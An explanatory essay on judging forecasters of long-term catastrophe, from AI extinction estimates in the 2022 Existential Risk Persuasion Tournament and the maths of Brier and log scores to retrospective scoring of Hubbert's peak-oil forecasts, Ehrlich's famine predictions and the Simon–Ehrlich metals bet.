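# Judging forecasters of long-term catastrophe before their predictions can be checked

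## What is being judged, and how forecasts are normally scored

People who study the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often express their view as a single probability, nicknamed p(doom), that AI will cause human extinction, or a catastrophe of similar size, by some date. They agree very little about this number. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects guesses that run from 0 percent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) through about 50 percent (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks) to almost 100 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades). Nobody can check these guesses now, and most of a century may pass before anybody can, but anyone who wants to use one has to decide whose to trust.

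The most systematic record of the disagreement comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June through October 2022. Bridget Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the institute, counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. A question resolves when its outcome is known and forecasts on it can be scored. The experts were people who worked professionally on AI, nuclear war, biological risks or climate change, regardless of their forecasting record.

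Neither group was a random sample. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described the recruitment in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which of them counted as experts. The most worried experts may have felt too busy to spend about 50 hours on forecasts. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong. So selection may have left both groups with fewer people who held extreme views.

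The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next the organizers merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise again. At every stage participants wrote down the reasons for their forecasts. Everyone answered the core questions about extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

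Money entered in several ways. For the shorter-run questions the organizers set aside funds for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. A bonus due in 2100 would motivate almost nobody, so on the long-run questions participants gave their own belief without payment, and then earned money for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. Teammates also voted on whose comments had helped most, and the winners received cash prizes. The medians that people quote from the XPT come mainly from the unpaid answers. Karger gave these figures for events by 2100:

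| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | Domain experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Human extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | about 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters', but the gap disappears for asteroids and other natural causes. Karger takes this as evidence against the explanation that experts inflate every small probability. The two groups agree when the past supplies a base rate, meaning the frequency with which events of that kind have happened, but disagree when it doesn't.

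Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of argument did little to change either side's views. They suggest that participants looked for confirming evidence when they were at less risk of being embarrassed by the facts. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. A follow-up project brought together 22 people chosen for their opposed views, with one side at about 25 percent and the other at about 0.1 percent. Karger says they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments well, but their views converged very little.

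The numbers may also not reflect firm beliefs. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) pointed out that, in a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, asking for odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute replied that tournament participants were probably less susceptible to this effect, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems plausible, but it doesn't tell us how much less susceptible they were.

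The choice between the groups affects research that relies on their forecasts. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy (2023) needed a probability of biological catastrophe to work out whether faster science is worth its dangers. He treated the XPT as the best available source. According to the interview with Karger, Clancy's results differed greatly depending on which group's forecasts he used.

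### Scoring a probability

A single outcome can't show whether a 70 percent forecast was right or wrong, so judging a forecaster normally takes many questions. One measure is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives 10 percent to each of two hundred events and about twenty happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is not enough by itself. Someone who gave every day the same chance of rain, equal to the local long-run frequency, would be well calibrated but unable to tell which days were more likely to be rainy.

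Scoring rules measure calibration together with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same 80 percent scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not, and higher is better. Confident errors score very badly under the log score, and a forecast of exactly 0 percent scores minus infinity if the event happens.

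Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Not every rule has this property. If the penalty were simply the gap between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed that an event had a 10 percent chance would do better to report 0 percent. Reporting 10 percent would bring a penalty of 0.9 one time in ten and 0.1 the other nine times, so the forecaster would expect an average penalty of 0.18. Reporting 0 percent would lower that average to 0.10.

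The Brier score removes the incentive to misreport by squaring the gap between forecast and outcome. The honest report of 10 percent receives an average penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for a report of either 0 or 20 percent. The honest report also has the best average log score, at −0.33, compared with −0.35 for a report of 5 percent and −0.36 for 20 percent.

If extinction forecasts were scored with the plain-gap penalty, everyone who believed the risk was below 50 percent would do best to report zero, and the difference between 0.38 and 3 percent would disappear from the data.

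Of the two proper rules, the log score is more useful for very small probabilities. Suppose an event happens after three forecasters gave it probabilities of 3 percent, 0.38 percent (about one in 260) and one in a million. Their Brier scores are 0.941, 0.992 and 0.999998, so the last two forecasts look almost equally bad. Their log scores are −3.5, −5.6 and −13.8, which show the large difference between those two forecasts. That difference surely matters if the event was a catastrophe that society might have insured or prepared against.

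### From scores to trust

The log score also bears on which forecaster to believe, through its connection with the Bayes factor. This factor is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability another gave it. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, someone who had placed odds on the first forecaster's probabilities being right rather than the second's should multiply those odds by the Bayes factor once the outcome is known.

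Suppose Anna and Ben forecast three questions. Anna gave 80, 60 and 90 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and Ben gave 60, 70 and 50 percent. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.432 for Anna and 0.21 for Ben, so the Bayes factor is 0.432/0.21, or about 2.06 in Anna's favor. Their total log scores are −0.84 and −1.56. The difference is 0.72, which is the natural logarithm of 2.06. This holds for any number of questions, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are Anna's probabilities for what happened, and *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on are Ben's, then

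(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + …) − (ln *q*₁ + ln *q*₂ + …) = ln [(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × …) / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × …)].

Scoring two forecasters by the log rule is therefore the same as updating one's trust between them. An observer who started with even odds on Anna and Ben should now put about 67 percent on Anna.

If the questions are related, each probability should be the one the forecaster would have given after learning the earlier outcomes. Otherwise the sum counts a single surprise several times. The Bayes factor also measures only how well one forecaster did relative to another, so it can strongly favor Anna even when both she and Ben are far from the truth. Karger makes a similar point about the XPT when he cautions against assuming that the right answer lies between the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts, since both groups could be too high or both too low.

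The method works on ordinary questions because evidence accumulates. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, an analysis of data from forecasting competitions, found that personality and ability tests help identify good forecasters while their records are short, but past performance becomes the stronger predictor as more results come in.

### What the year 2100 would reveal

If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, that outcome will be only weak evidence about whether the superforecasters or the AI experts forecast better. The superforecasters will have given it a probability of 99.62 percent and the AI experts 97 percent, so the Bayes factor is 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. After waiting 78 years, someone who had trusted the two groups equally would raise their confidence in the superforecasters from 50 percent to 50.7 percent.

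Larger disagreements do somewhat better:

| Forecasts compared | Bayes factor for the lower forecast if there is no extinction | Bayes factor for the higher forecast if there is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% and 3% | 1.03 | 8 |
| 0.12% and 20% | 1.25 | 167 |
| 0.1% and 25% | 1.33 | 250 |
| 0.38% and 50% | 2.0 | 132 |
| 0.38% and 99% | 100 | 261 |

Survival would count heavily against a forecaster who had been nearly certain of doom, but only modestly against one who had put the risk at 20 or 25 percent, because that forecaster also thought survival was likely. In the follow-up project, the skeptics put the risk at 0.1 percent and the opposing group put it at 25 percent. Even with that gap, an observer who started out thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would, after seeing survival, give the skeptics only a 57 percent chance of being right.

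Apart from the factor of 100 against a forecaster at 99 percent, the large numbers all depend on extinction, which would leave nobody to score the forecasts. Every comparison anyone ever makes on this question will therefore favor whoever gave the lower number. For the same reason, no scoring rule is proper when forecasters collect their reward only if humanity survives. Under the Brier score, for instance, a surviving forecaster's penalty is the square of the stated probability, so forecasters minimize it by saying zero, whatever they believe.

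A decade without extinction would provide almost no evidence about whether the superforecasters or the AI experts are right. If each group's risk were spread evenly over the years to 2100, which is a crude assumption, the Bayes factor between the two groups after those ten years would be about 1.003.

The year 2100 might not settle what the two sides disagree about. In the follow-up project, Karger's team also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, and the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. The worried group put the probability at 40 percent and the skeptics put it at 30 percent. Much of their disagreement seems to be about timing. If no catastrophe has happened by 2100, that would fit both the skeptics' expectation that the danger comes later and the view that there was never much danger.

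### Three obstacles and two responses

Three obstacles make it hard to judge these forecasters by the usual means. Feedback on long-term forecasts arrives too late to correct anyone. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) add in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that good near-term proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find. The events are also rare, which would be a problem even with quick feedback. Karger gives the example of a set of events that each have a one-in-a-billion chance. Almost certainly none of them happens, so it is hard to tell the forecaster who said 1 percent from the one who said one in a million.

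The remaining obstacle is the lack of a close precedent. A person may at first know as little about the yearly risk of death by lightning as about the risk of extinction from AI, but they can estimate the lightning risk by counting last year's deaths. Karger hopes to start with such cases and move to harder ones, for example by asking about lightning deaths fifty years from now, where a base rate exists but fits less well. People who agree on everything so far still disagree about whether skill at one kind of question carries over to another, which is called the problem of transfer.

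In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use the term Radical Skepticism for the view that long-range forecasting in human affairs soon becomes hopeless, because small errors compound and history turns on accidents. Applied to extinction, this view implies that a good record on elections or gold prices is no reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of the risk, whether it is 3 percent or 0.38 percent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that governments should not base policy on such estimates.

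The opposing view, which Tetlock and colleagues call Moderate Meliorism, holds that predictability fades faster in some subjects than in others, and that in some subjects scoring can detect skill at forecasting a decade or more ahead. Its adherents can accept that the evidence on extinction will be indirect and weak, and still maintain that it should slightly change how much we trust a forecaster. The evidence from the XPT's own milestones has been weak so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk.

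## Peak oil: a forecaster who was right in 1970 and wrong later

Nobody can score forecasts about 2100 yet, but the dates of some older long-range warnings have passed. One of the best documented is about peak oil, the point at which oil output begins a permanent decline because the oil is running out. In March 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute that US output would peak between about 1965 and 1970. Output did peak in 1970 and then fell for most of the next 38 years, which convinced many people that his method worked. But output recovered after 2008, and in 2018 it passed the 1970 record.

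Observers in the 1970s were in much the same position as people who now have to judge forecasts of AI risk. Hubbert had correctly predicted a milestone, meaning a near-term event that seems to bear on a more distant outcome, and observers had to decide how far to trust his longer-term forecasts.

### How an assumed total fixes the peak

Hubbert's *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956) starts from the fact that fossil fuels took about 500 million years to form, so for practical purposes the supply is fixed. Output from a fixed supply starts at zero and must return to zero when the supply is gone. On a graph of yearly output against time, the area under the curve up to any date equals the quantity extracted by then, so the area under the whole curve equals the total that will ever be extracted. Assuming a recoverable total therefore fixes the area under the whole curve.

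This still leaves many possible shapes, but past output rules most of them out. By the start of 1956 the United States had produced about 52.5 billion of the 150 billion barrels that Hubbert estimated were recoverable in total, which left about 97.5 billion for the rest of the curve. Annual output had reached 2.42 billion barrels in 1955 and was still rising, so the curve had to keep rising for a while and still leave room for a long decline as old fields ran down. Within those limits, Hubbert found it almost impossible to draw a curve that peaked much later than 1965.

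He then supposed that his total was 50 billion barrels too low, a shortfall equal to eight oil fields the size of East Texas. Raising the total to 200 billion barrels delayed the predicted peak only to about 1970.

Hubbert drew these curves by hand. According to Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, he later based them on the logistic equation, which the Belgian demographer Pierre François Verhulst had originally derived:

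dQ/dt = aQ(1 − Q/Q∞)

Here *Q* is the quantity produced so far, dQ/dt is output per year, *Q*∞ is the eventual total, and *a* is the initial growth rate. While *Q* is small, output grows almost exponentially. As *Q* approaches *Q*∞, the term in brackets shrinks toward zero, and so does output. The right-hand side equals aQ − aQ²/Q∞, and its slope with respect to *Q* is a − 2aQ/Q∞. The slope is zero when *Q* is half of *Q*∞, so output peaks when half the total has been produced.

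Solving the equation gives the time left until the peak as (1/*a*) × ln[(*Q*∞ − *Q*)/*Q*]. Hubbert's 1956 figures, with a total of 150 billion barrels, give *a* = 2.42/[52.5 × (1 − 52.5/150)] = 0.071. The logarithm of 97.5/52.5 is 0.62, so the time left is 0.62/0.071, or 8.7 years. This puts the peak in late 1964, matching what Hubbert found by drawing.

Other people believed in much larger totals. Deming cites a 1956 report in which the US Department of the Interior considered 300 billion barrels reasonable. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* quotes a 1962 letter by Vincent McKelvey, a geologist at the US Geological Survey and later its director, who called a colleague's estimate of 590 billion barrels conservative. Putting these totals into the same formula gives the following dates:

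| Assumed US total (billion barrels) | Year of peak | Output at peak (billion barrels a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (Hubbert's main estimate) | 1965 | 2.7 |
| 200 (Hubbert's higher figure) | 1972 | 3.1 |
| 300 (Department of the Interior) | 1984 | 4.2 |
| 590 (the estimate McKelvey called conservative) | 2002 | 7.5 |

### American output since 1956

US oil output peaked in 1970 at an average of 9.6 million barrels a day, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Hubbert's date was impressively close for a forecast made fourteen years earlier, but only his higher estimate gave that date. His main estimate implied a peak in 1965, when output was 7.8 million barrels a day according to the US Department of Energy. Output rose by almost a quarter over the next five years.

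Even Hubbert's higher curve was too low. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*, he expected a peak of 3 billion barrels a year, but the country produced 3.5 billion in 1970, about 17 percent more.

The decline was uneven. Output reached a second, lower peak of 8.97 million barrels a day in 1985, helped by Alaska, which had produced nothing in 1955 and briefly overtook Texas in 1988. By 2008, US output had fallen to 5.0 million barrels a day.

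Then companies learned to combine horizontal drilling, in which a well turns sideways to follow a layer of rock, with hydraulic fracturing, in which high-pressure fluid cracks the rock. This let them extract "tight oil" from rock too dense for ordinary wells. Output reached a record 10.96 million barrels a day in 2018, according to EIA's *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018* (2019). It set another record of 13.7 million in 2025, and EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts 13.9 million for 2026 and 14.3 million for 2027.

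Hubbert's error in the level of output grew much larger after 1970. The United States produced 4.5 billion barrels in 2019, which Deming finds was more than 13 times the output on the 1956 curve that Hubbert thought most likely, and more than 6 times the output on his higher curve. By the end of 2021 the country had produced a total of 239 billion barrels. Adding the yearly figures from EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil Supply & Disposition* brings the total to about 253 billion by the end of 2024, and the country produced another 5 billion in 2025.

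Hubbert's forecast for natural gas, which people quote much less often, went wrong in a similar way. He expected US gas output to peak around 1970 at about 14 trillion cubic feet a year. Output reached a temporary peak in 1973, but at about 22 trillion, and shale drilling later took it far higher.

### Why the 1970 peak was a weak test

When Hubbert raised his assumed total from 150 to 200 billion barrels, the predicted peak moved by only five years. A hand-drawn curve can't be expected to be accurate to within a few years, so a peak in 1970 couldn't show which total was right, or whether the true figure was somewhat higher. Both totals later proved too low. If he had known in 1956 that the country would produce at least 258 billion barrels, the logistic formula would have given him a peak around 1980, about ten years too late.

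The larger problem is that the date depended on Hubbert's estimate of reserves, which he defined as oil "producible by methods now in use". He expected better recovery from old fields to slow the decline after the peak, but not to change the date much. Drilling methods that arrived in the 2000s could not affect a peak in 1970, so two forecasters could have agreed on that date and still disagreed about whether output would ever rise again.

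Hubbert's own paper described such a second climb in Illinois. Glacial deposits cover most of the state, so the first prospectors, from about 1905, relied on the few places where rock reached the surface. Within about five years they had made most of the discoveries possible that way, and output fell for 25 years. In 1937 companies began to explore with the seismograph, which uses vibrations to map buried rock, and by 1940 output reached a new peak about four times as high as the old one. Anyone who had fitted a single curve in 1930 would have concluded that the state's oil was nearly exhausted. Hubbert predicted a third cycle in Illinois, but he drew a single peak for the country as a whole.

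Some made-up probabilities illustrate what an observer should have learned from the 1970 peak. Suppose that one forecaster expected a single peak, another expected a peak followed by a second climb, and both gave a 40 percent chance to a peak between 1968 and 1972. A third, who believed in a total of 590 billion barrels, gave it 5 percent. The 1970 peak then favors each of the first two over the third by a Bayes factor of 8. The Bayes factor between the first two is 1, so the observer has no new reason to prefer either. A forecaster can be right about an early milestone for reasons that do not bear on the long-term prediction.

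Many people drew a stronger conclusion. Deming reports that the US National Academy of Sciences called Hubbert's theory a "mathematical proof" in a 1990 tribute to him. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter told the country that its oil and gas were running out. McKelvey, who had argued for years that technology would enlarge the supply, resigned under pressure as director of the Geological Survey, effective January 1978.

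Deming argues that the flaw was visible from the start, because Hubbert conceded in 1941 that output could pass through "one or more maxima". If another peak is always possible, Deming says, no single curve has any predictive value. His paper is openly polemical and spends pages on Hubbert's youthful enthusiasm for technocracy, a 1930s movement that wanted technical experts to run the economy. His conclusion also goes too far, since Hubbert's curve did much better over its first few decades than the official estimates did. But Deming has good evidence that it was unsafe to assume a single peak. Hubbert had used Ohio as his example of a state whose output rose to a cluster of peaks in the 1890s and then slowly declined. In 2019 Ohio produced more than 27 million barrels, exceeding its output in the 1890s.

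Other critics object to the bell shape. Michael Lynch, an energy economist whom Deming quotes, points out that Hubbert admitted he had no underlying reason to use it. The geologist Peter McCabe argued in 1998 that demand shapes a production curve as much as the available supply does. His example is Pennsylvania anthracite, a hard coal whose output followed a symmetrical Hubbert curve almost perfectly. Output declined because people stopped buying anthracite, and plenty of it is still in the ground. So a good fit to the curve is not enough to show that a resource is running out.

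### The world forecasts

Hubbert's forecast for the world was much less accurate. He assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and a maximum output about two and a half times the rate of the mid-1950s, which placed the peak at about 2000. World output in the mid-1950s was between 5 and 6 billion barrels a year, so the maximum would have been roughly 12 to 14 billion. Deming puts actual output at 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 and 34 billion in 2018.

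There was reason at the time to distrust Hubbert's date for a peak half a century away, because the estimate of Middle Eastern oil behind it had more than doubled within a decade. He took most of his regional estimates from L. G. Weeks, a geologist at Standard Oil of New Jersey, who had put the Middle East at 155 billion barrels a few years earlier. New discoveries had already forced Hubbert to raise that to 375 billion, and he called the new figure a rough order of magnitude.

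Later forecasters also predicted a peak, but gave different dates. Carter said in 1977 that world output could probably rise for another six or eight years. In 1998 Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, who had both worked in the oil industry for decades, published *The End of Cheap Oil* in *Scientific American*. Deming summarizes their forecast as a peak shortly after 2000 followed by an irreversible decline, based on a single bell-shaped curve. The article was a little more cautious, predicting that conventional oil production would begin to decline, probably within ten years. Kenneth Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist who had worked with Hubbert, named Thanksgiving Day 2005 as the date of the world peak.

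Ugo Bardi, a chemist and longtime member of the peak oil movement, defends the forecasts in *Peak Oil, 20 Years Later* (2018). He concedes that Hubbert's followers got the date of the world peak wrong and misjudged unconventional oil, which includes tight oil. But he maintains that the theory's predictions were generally correct, that its warning was valuable, and that the data never gave a compelling reason to reject it. In his view, people rejected it because it conflicted with their belief in endless economic growth. He also saw signs in 2018 that the peak might finally be arriving.

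Part of this defense is sound. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises industrialized countries, wrote in its 2010 outlook that conventional crude production had peaked in 2006 at about 70 million barrels a day. Campbell and Laherrère had limited their forecast to conventional oil from the start, so the restriction was not an excuse invented afterward, and the forecast as worded did fairly well.

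But most readers wanted to know whether the world would run short of oil. Answering that from a forecast of conventional output also requires predicting how much unconventional oil would arrive when prices rose, which was exactly what the critics disputed. By making his admission about unconventional oil, Bardi therefore concedes the main point in dispute. Hubbert had been more careful about this than some of his followers, writing that a peak would not necessarily leave the country without liquid fuel, because other fossil fuels could supply it.

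It is harder to decide whether the warning was useful. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy*, a favorable account by geologists, calls the US forecasts prescient and notes that they implied a growing dependence on imported oil. According to Deming, US imports had almost doubled, to 6.2 million barrels a day, by 1973, when Arab producers imposed their embargo. A government that had believed Hubbert in 1956 would have been better prepared. Deming counters that fear of scarcity later led governments to waste money on alternatives to oil, but he admits that the cost is hard to quantify.

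Bardi himself criticizes the peak oil movement for treating the peak as an apocalypse. Some members stocked food and guns because they expected society to collapse, although nothing in the model supported that expectation. A forecast that oil output will decline and a forecast that the decline will cause society to collapse need separate evidence, even when the same person makes both.

### How the optimists did

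The people who expected plenty of oil also made large errors. In 1957 the oil economist Richard Gonzalez wrote that estimates of 150 to 200 billion barrels would prove too low because of better techniques and new discoveries. He was right, but the US took more than fifty years to produce enough oil to show it. Official estimates in the 1960s were much higher, some of them 650 billion barrels or more. The US has still produced well under half of that, and anyone who expected its output to rise in the 1970s or 1980s because of those estimates was wrong.

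More recent official projections are easier to score. Wachtmeister, Henke and Höök (2018), in *Oil projections in retrospect*, collected the projections in the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* from 2000 to 2016 and compared them with what happened. Their average errors, regardless of direction, were:

| IEA projection | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Conventional oil outside OPEC, five years ahead | 4.8% |
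| Oil from OPEC countries, five years ahead | 8.9% |
| Unconventional oil | 37% |
| Total world supply | 4% |
| Oil price | 37% |

The International Energy Agency's projection for total oil supply was more accurate than any of its parts because errors in opposite directions canceled out. The agency repeatedly had to lower its figures for the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), and in later years it had to raise those for unconventional oil, especially American tight oil. Someone who looked only at the total would have overestimated how well the agency understood the oil market.

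An error of 4 percent is also less impressive than it sounds, because world output changes slowly. Deming's figures imply growth of about 1.1 percent a year between 1977 and 2018. At that rate, a forecast of no change would be off by about 5 percent after five years. The comparison is rough because the periods and definitions differ, but it suggests that the IEA's skill at predicting total output was modest.

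The agencies resist this kind of scoring. Inspectioneering (2025) reports that the IEA describes its scenarios as possible outcomes under various assumptions, not as forecasts. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) likewise calls its contents "not a set of predictions", although the EIA publishes reviews of how earlier editions compared with events. If an agency offers several scenarios without probabilities, readers can almost always find one that came close to what happened. Hubbert's two curves pose a milder version of this problem. He attached no probability to either, so nobody can calculate a Brier or log score for him.

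### Peak demand and the war of 2026

Forecasters now argue mainly about when oil demand will peak. Argus Media reports that in the IEA's 2025 outlook, demand peaks at 102 million barrels a day around 2030 if governments carry out the policies they have announced. If they only keep the policies already in force, demand rises from 100 million in 2024 to 113 million by 2050. Evans (2026), in *'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, finds that the main scenarios changed little in the 2026 edition, which adds a scenario with a steeper decline for oil and gas.

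OPEC expects no peak in oil demand. Its 2026 outlook projects that demand will rise from 105.1 million barrels a day in 2025 to 113.3 million in 2030, according to MarineLink's *OPEC Maintains Robust Oil Growth Forecast Over Next Four Years* (2026), which adds that OPEC's members depend on oil for much of their government income. Kemelova's *OPEC Sees Global Oil Demand Rising to 124 Million Barrels Per Day* (2026) reports that OPEC expects demand to reach that level by 2050. The IEA and OPEC start from different baselines, so it is fairer to compare growth. OPEC expects demand to grow by about 8 million barrels a day from 2025 to 2030, while the IEA's announced-policies scenario projects growth of about 2 million from 2024 to 2030. BP once projected that demand could peak as early as 2025, but BusinessDay reports that it has since pushed the date back.

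World oil output fell sharply in 2026 for reasons unrelated to depletion. The war with Iran disrupted exports through the Strait of Hormuz, and from March through September supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). By October it had recovered to 105.4 million barrels a day. A forecaster who had predicted in 1998 that depletion would cut world output in 2026 would have deserved almost no credit for getting the year right.

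### What an evaluator could have concluded in 1975, 1998 and 2008

By 1975 an evaluator had good reason to trust Hubbert over the Geological Survey about US output in the following decade or two. The US had produced roughly 95 billion barrels by the end of 1970. If the peak marks the halfway point, the total would be 190 billion, inside Hubbert's range. This agreement didn't independently confirm his estimate, because the calculation assumed the single symmetrical curve that was in doubt. The evaluator could also have noticed that world output was already well above the maximum in Hubbert's world forecast. A fair evaluator would have placed high trust in Hubbert on US output with existing methods, but little added trust in him on future technology or the rest of the world.

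By 1998 American oil production had been in decline for 28 years, too long to plausibly be a temporary dip. But Campbell and Laherrère were applying the method to the world, where it had a poor record. World output had kept growing long after the mid-1980s, when Carter had expected it to stop, and Hubbert's estimate of the world total was clearly too low. An evaluator could reasonably have taken Campbell and Laherrère's forecast for conventional oil seriously while doubting that a general shortage would follow.

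The theory looked strongest in 2008. US output was at its lowest in decades, conventional crude had stopped growing, and oil prices reached a record that summer. But there was already evidence against Hubbert's total. Subtracting the output of later years from Deming's 239 billion barrels leaves roughly 198 billion produced by the end of 2008, almost reaching the 200 billion that was Hubbert's higher estimate of all the oil the country would ever produce. The logistic curve for that estimate put output in 2008 at about 1.1 billion barrels a year, but it was still 1.8 billion, so the country would pass 200 billion within about two years even if shale drilling failed. An evaluator could have seen that the total was too low, but could hardly have foreseen that output would set a new record ten years later.

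## Famine, metals and climate: other long-range warnings

Hubbert's forecast covered one resource. In the decades after his 1956 paper, other scientists warned of mass famine, the collapse of industrial society and a warming climate. Enough time has passed to check many of their predictions.

### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". He added that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), Reason's obituary, quotes the passage and calls him "never right but never in doubt" in its subtitle.

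Famines in the 1970s killed far fewer people than Ehrlich had forecast. World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2024) lists 1.5 million excess deaths in Bangladesh in 1974, 1.2 million in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge and 230,000 in the Chinese province of Henan in 1975. According to the foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, great famines killed fewer than 9 million people between 1970 and 2022, compared with about 130 million in the century before. Even if all 9 million had died in the 1970s, Ehrlich's forecast would have been more than twenty times too high. The foundation attributes the famines of the 1970s largely to war, floods and government policy, not the causes Ehrlich had emphasized.

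The world's population kept growing, as Ehrlich predicted, from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to about 4.4 billion in 1980, but he was wrong about food. Farmers in Asia were already adopting high-yield wheat and rice when his book came out, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

Ehrlich gave no probability, but his wording suggests that he was almost certain. Suppose he had put the chance of famine on this scale at 99 percent and a rival had put it at 5 percent. The absence of such a famine would then favor the rival by a Bayes factor of 0.95/0.01, or 95. If Ehrlich had said 60 percent, the factor would have been only about 2.4, so most of the damage to his record comes from his certainty.

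### The bet on five metals

People who cite Ehrlich's record usually mention a bet he lost. The economist Julian Simon believed that human ingenuity would overcome shortages, and challenged anyone who disagreed to a bet. According to Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, the challenger could pick any resource and any future date, and Simon would pay if the price had risen by then. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

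Simon and Ehrlich worked out how much of each of five metals $200 would buy in September 1980, for a total of $1,000. Ten years later, the loser would pay the change in the bundle's value after inflation. All five metals had become cheaper by then. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) puts the fall at more than 60 percent for tin and tungsten and around 20 percent for copper, while nickel and chromium were only slightly cheaper and would have been more expensive than in 1980 if the bet had ended a year earlier.

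Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07. Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* gives the average fall in real prices as 36 percent, which would suggest a payment of only $360. The difference is due to inflation, since consumer prices rose by nearly 60 percent over the decade and $360 in 1980 dollars was worth about $570 in 1990 dollars.

Simon's win depended a lot on the starting date. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet with the same metals for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8 percent, and 59.5 percent of the 25-year periods. The decade from 1980 to 1990 was among the fifteen worst for him, and 1998 to 2008 was the best. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treated the metals as an investment portfolio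 and likewise concluded that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chose the portfolio carefully.

These reruns don't show that Ehrlich was right about scarcity. The 99 periods overlap heavily (those starting in 1950 and 1951 share nine of their ten years), so the data contain only about ten separate decades. If each side had an even chance in every decade, Ehrlich would win six or more out of ten about 38 percent of the time. An earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite used only the ten decades of the twentieth century and found that Simon would have won five. Our World in Data, which scored each metal separately, also found a roughly even split.

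The choice of start date can even reverse the result for a single metal. In *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Kirchner followed four of the five metals to 2024, leaving out tungsten. Copper cost more in 2024 than in 1980 but less than in 1900, while tin cost less than in 1980 but more than in 1900.

Suppose that Ehrlich's view implied a 75 percent chance that metal prices would rise over the ten years of the original bet, and Simon's view implied 45 percent, because prices swing widely even when nothing is running out. The fall in prices was then 2.2 times as likely on Simon's view as on Ehrlich's (0.55/0.25). That would move an observer from even odds to about 69 percent confidence in Simon's view, which is a real shift but much smaller than the bet's fame suggests.

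The longer record is stronger evidence for Simon. Our World in Data found that real prices of these metals have changed little since 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. That is hard to reconcile with the steep, lasting price rises that Ehrlich expected.

Ehrlich and Simon never agreed on a second bet. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a long list of new bets, and Simon refused them all because, according to *Truth Serum*, they did not really measure human wellbeing. His objection may have been fair, but it meant that each side could keep to the measures on which it expected to win, which an evaluator who looks only at accepted bets will miss.

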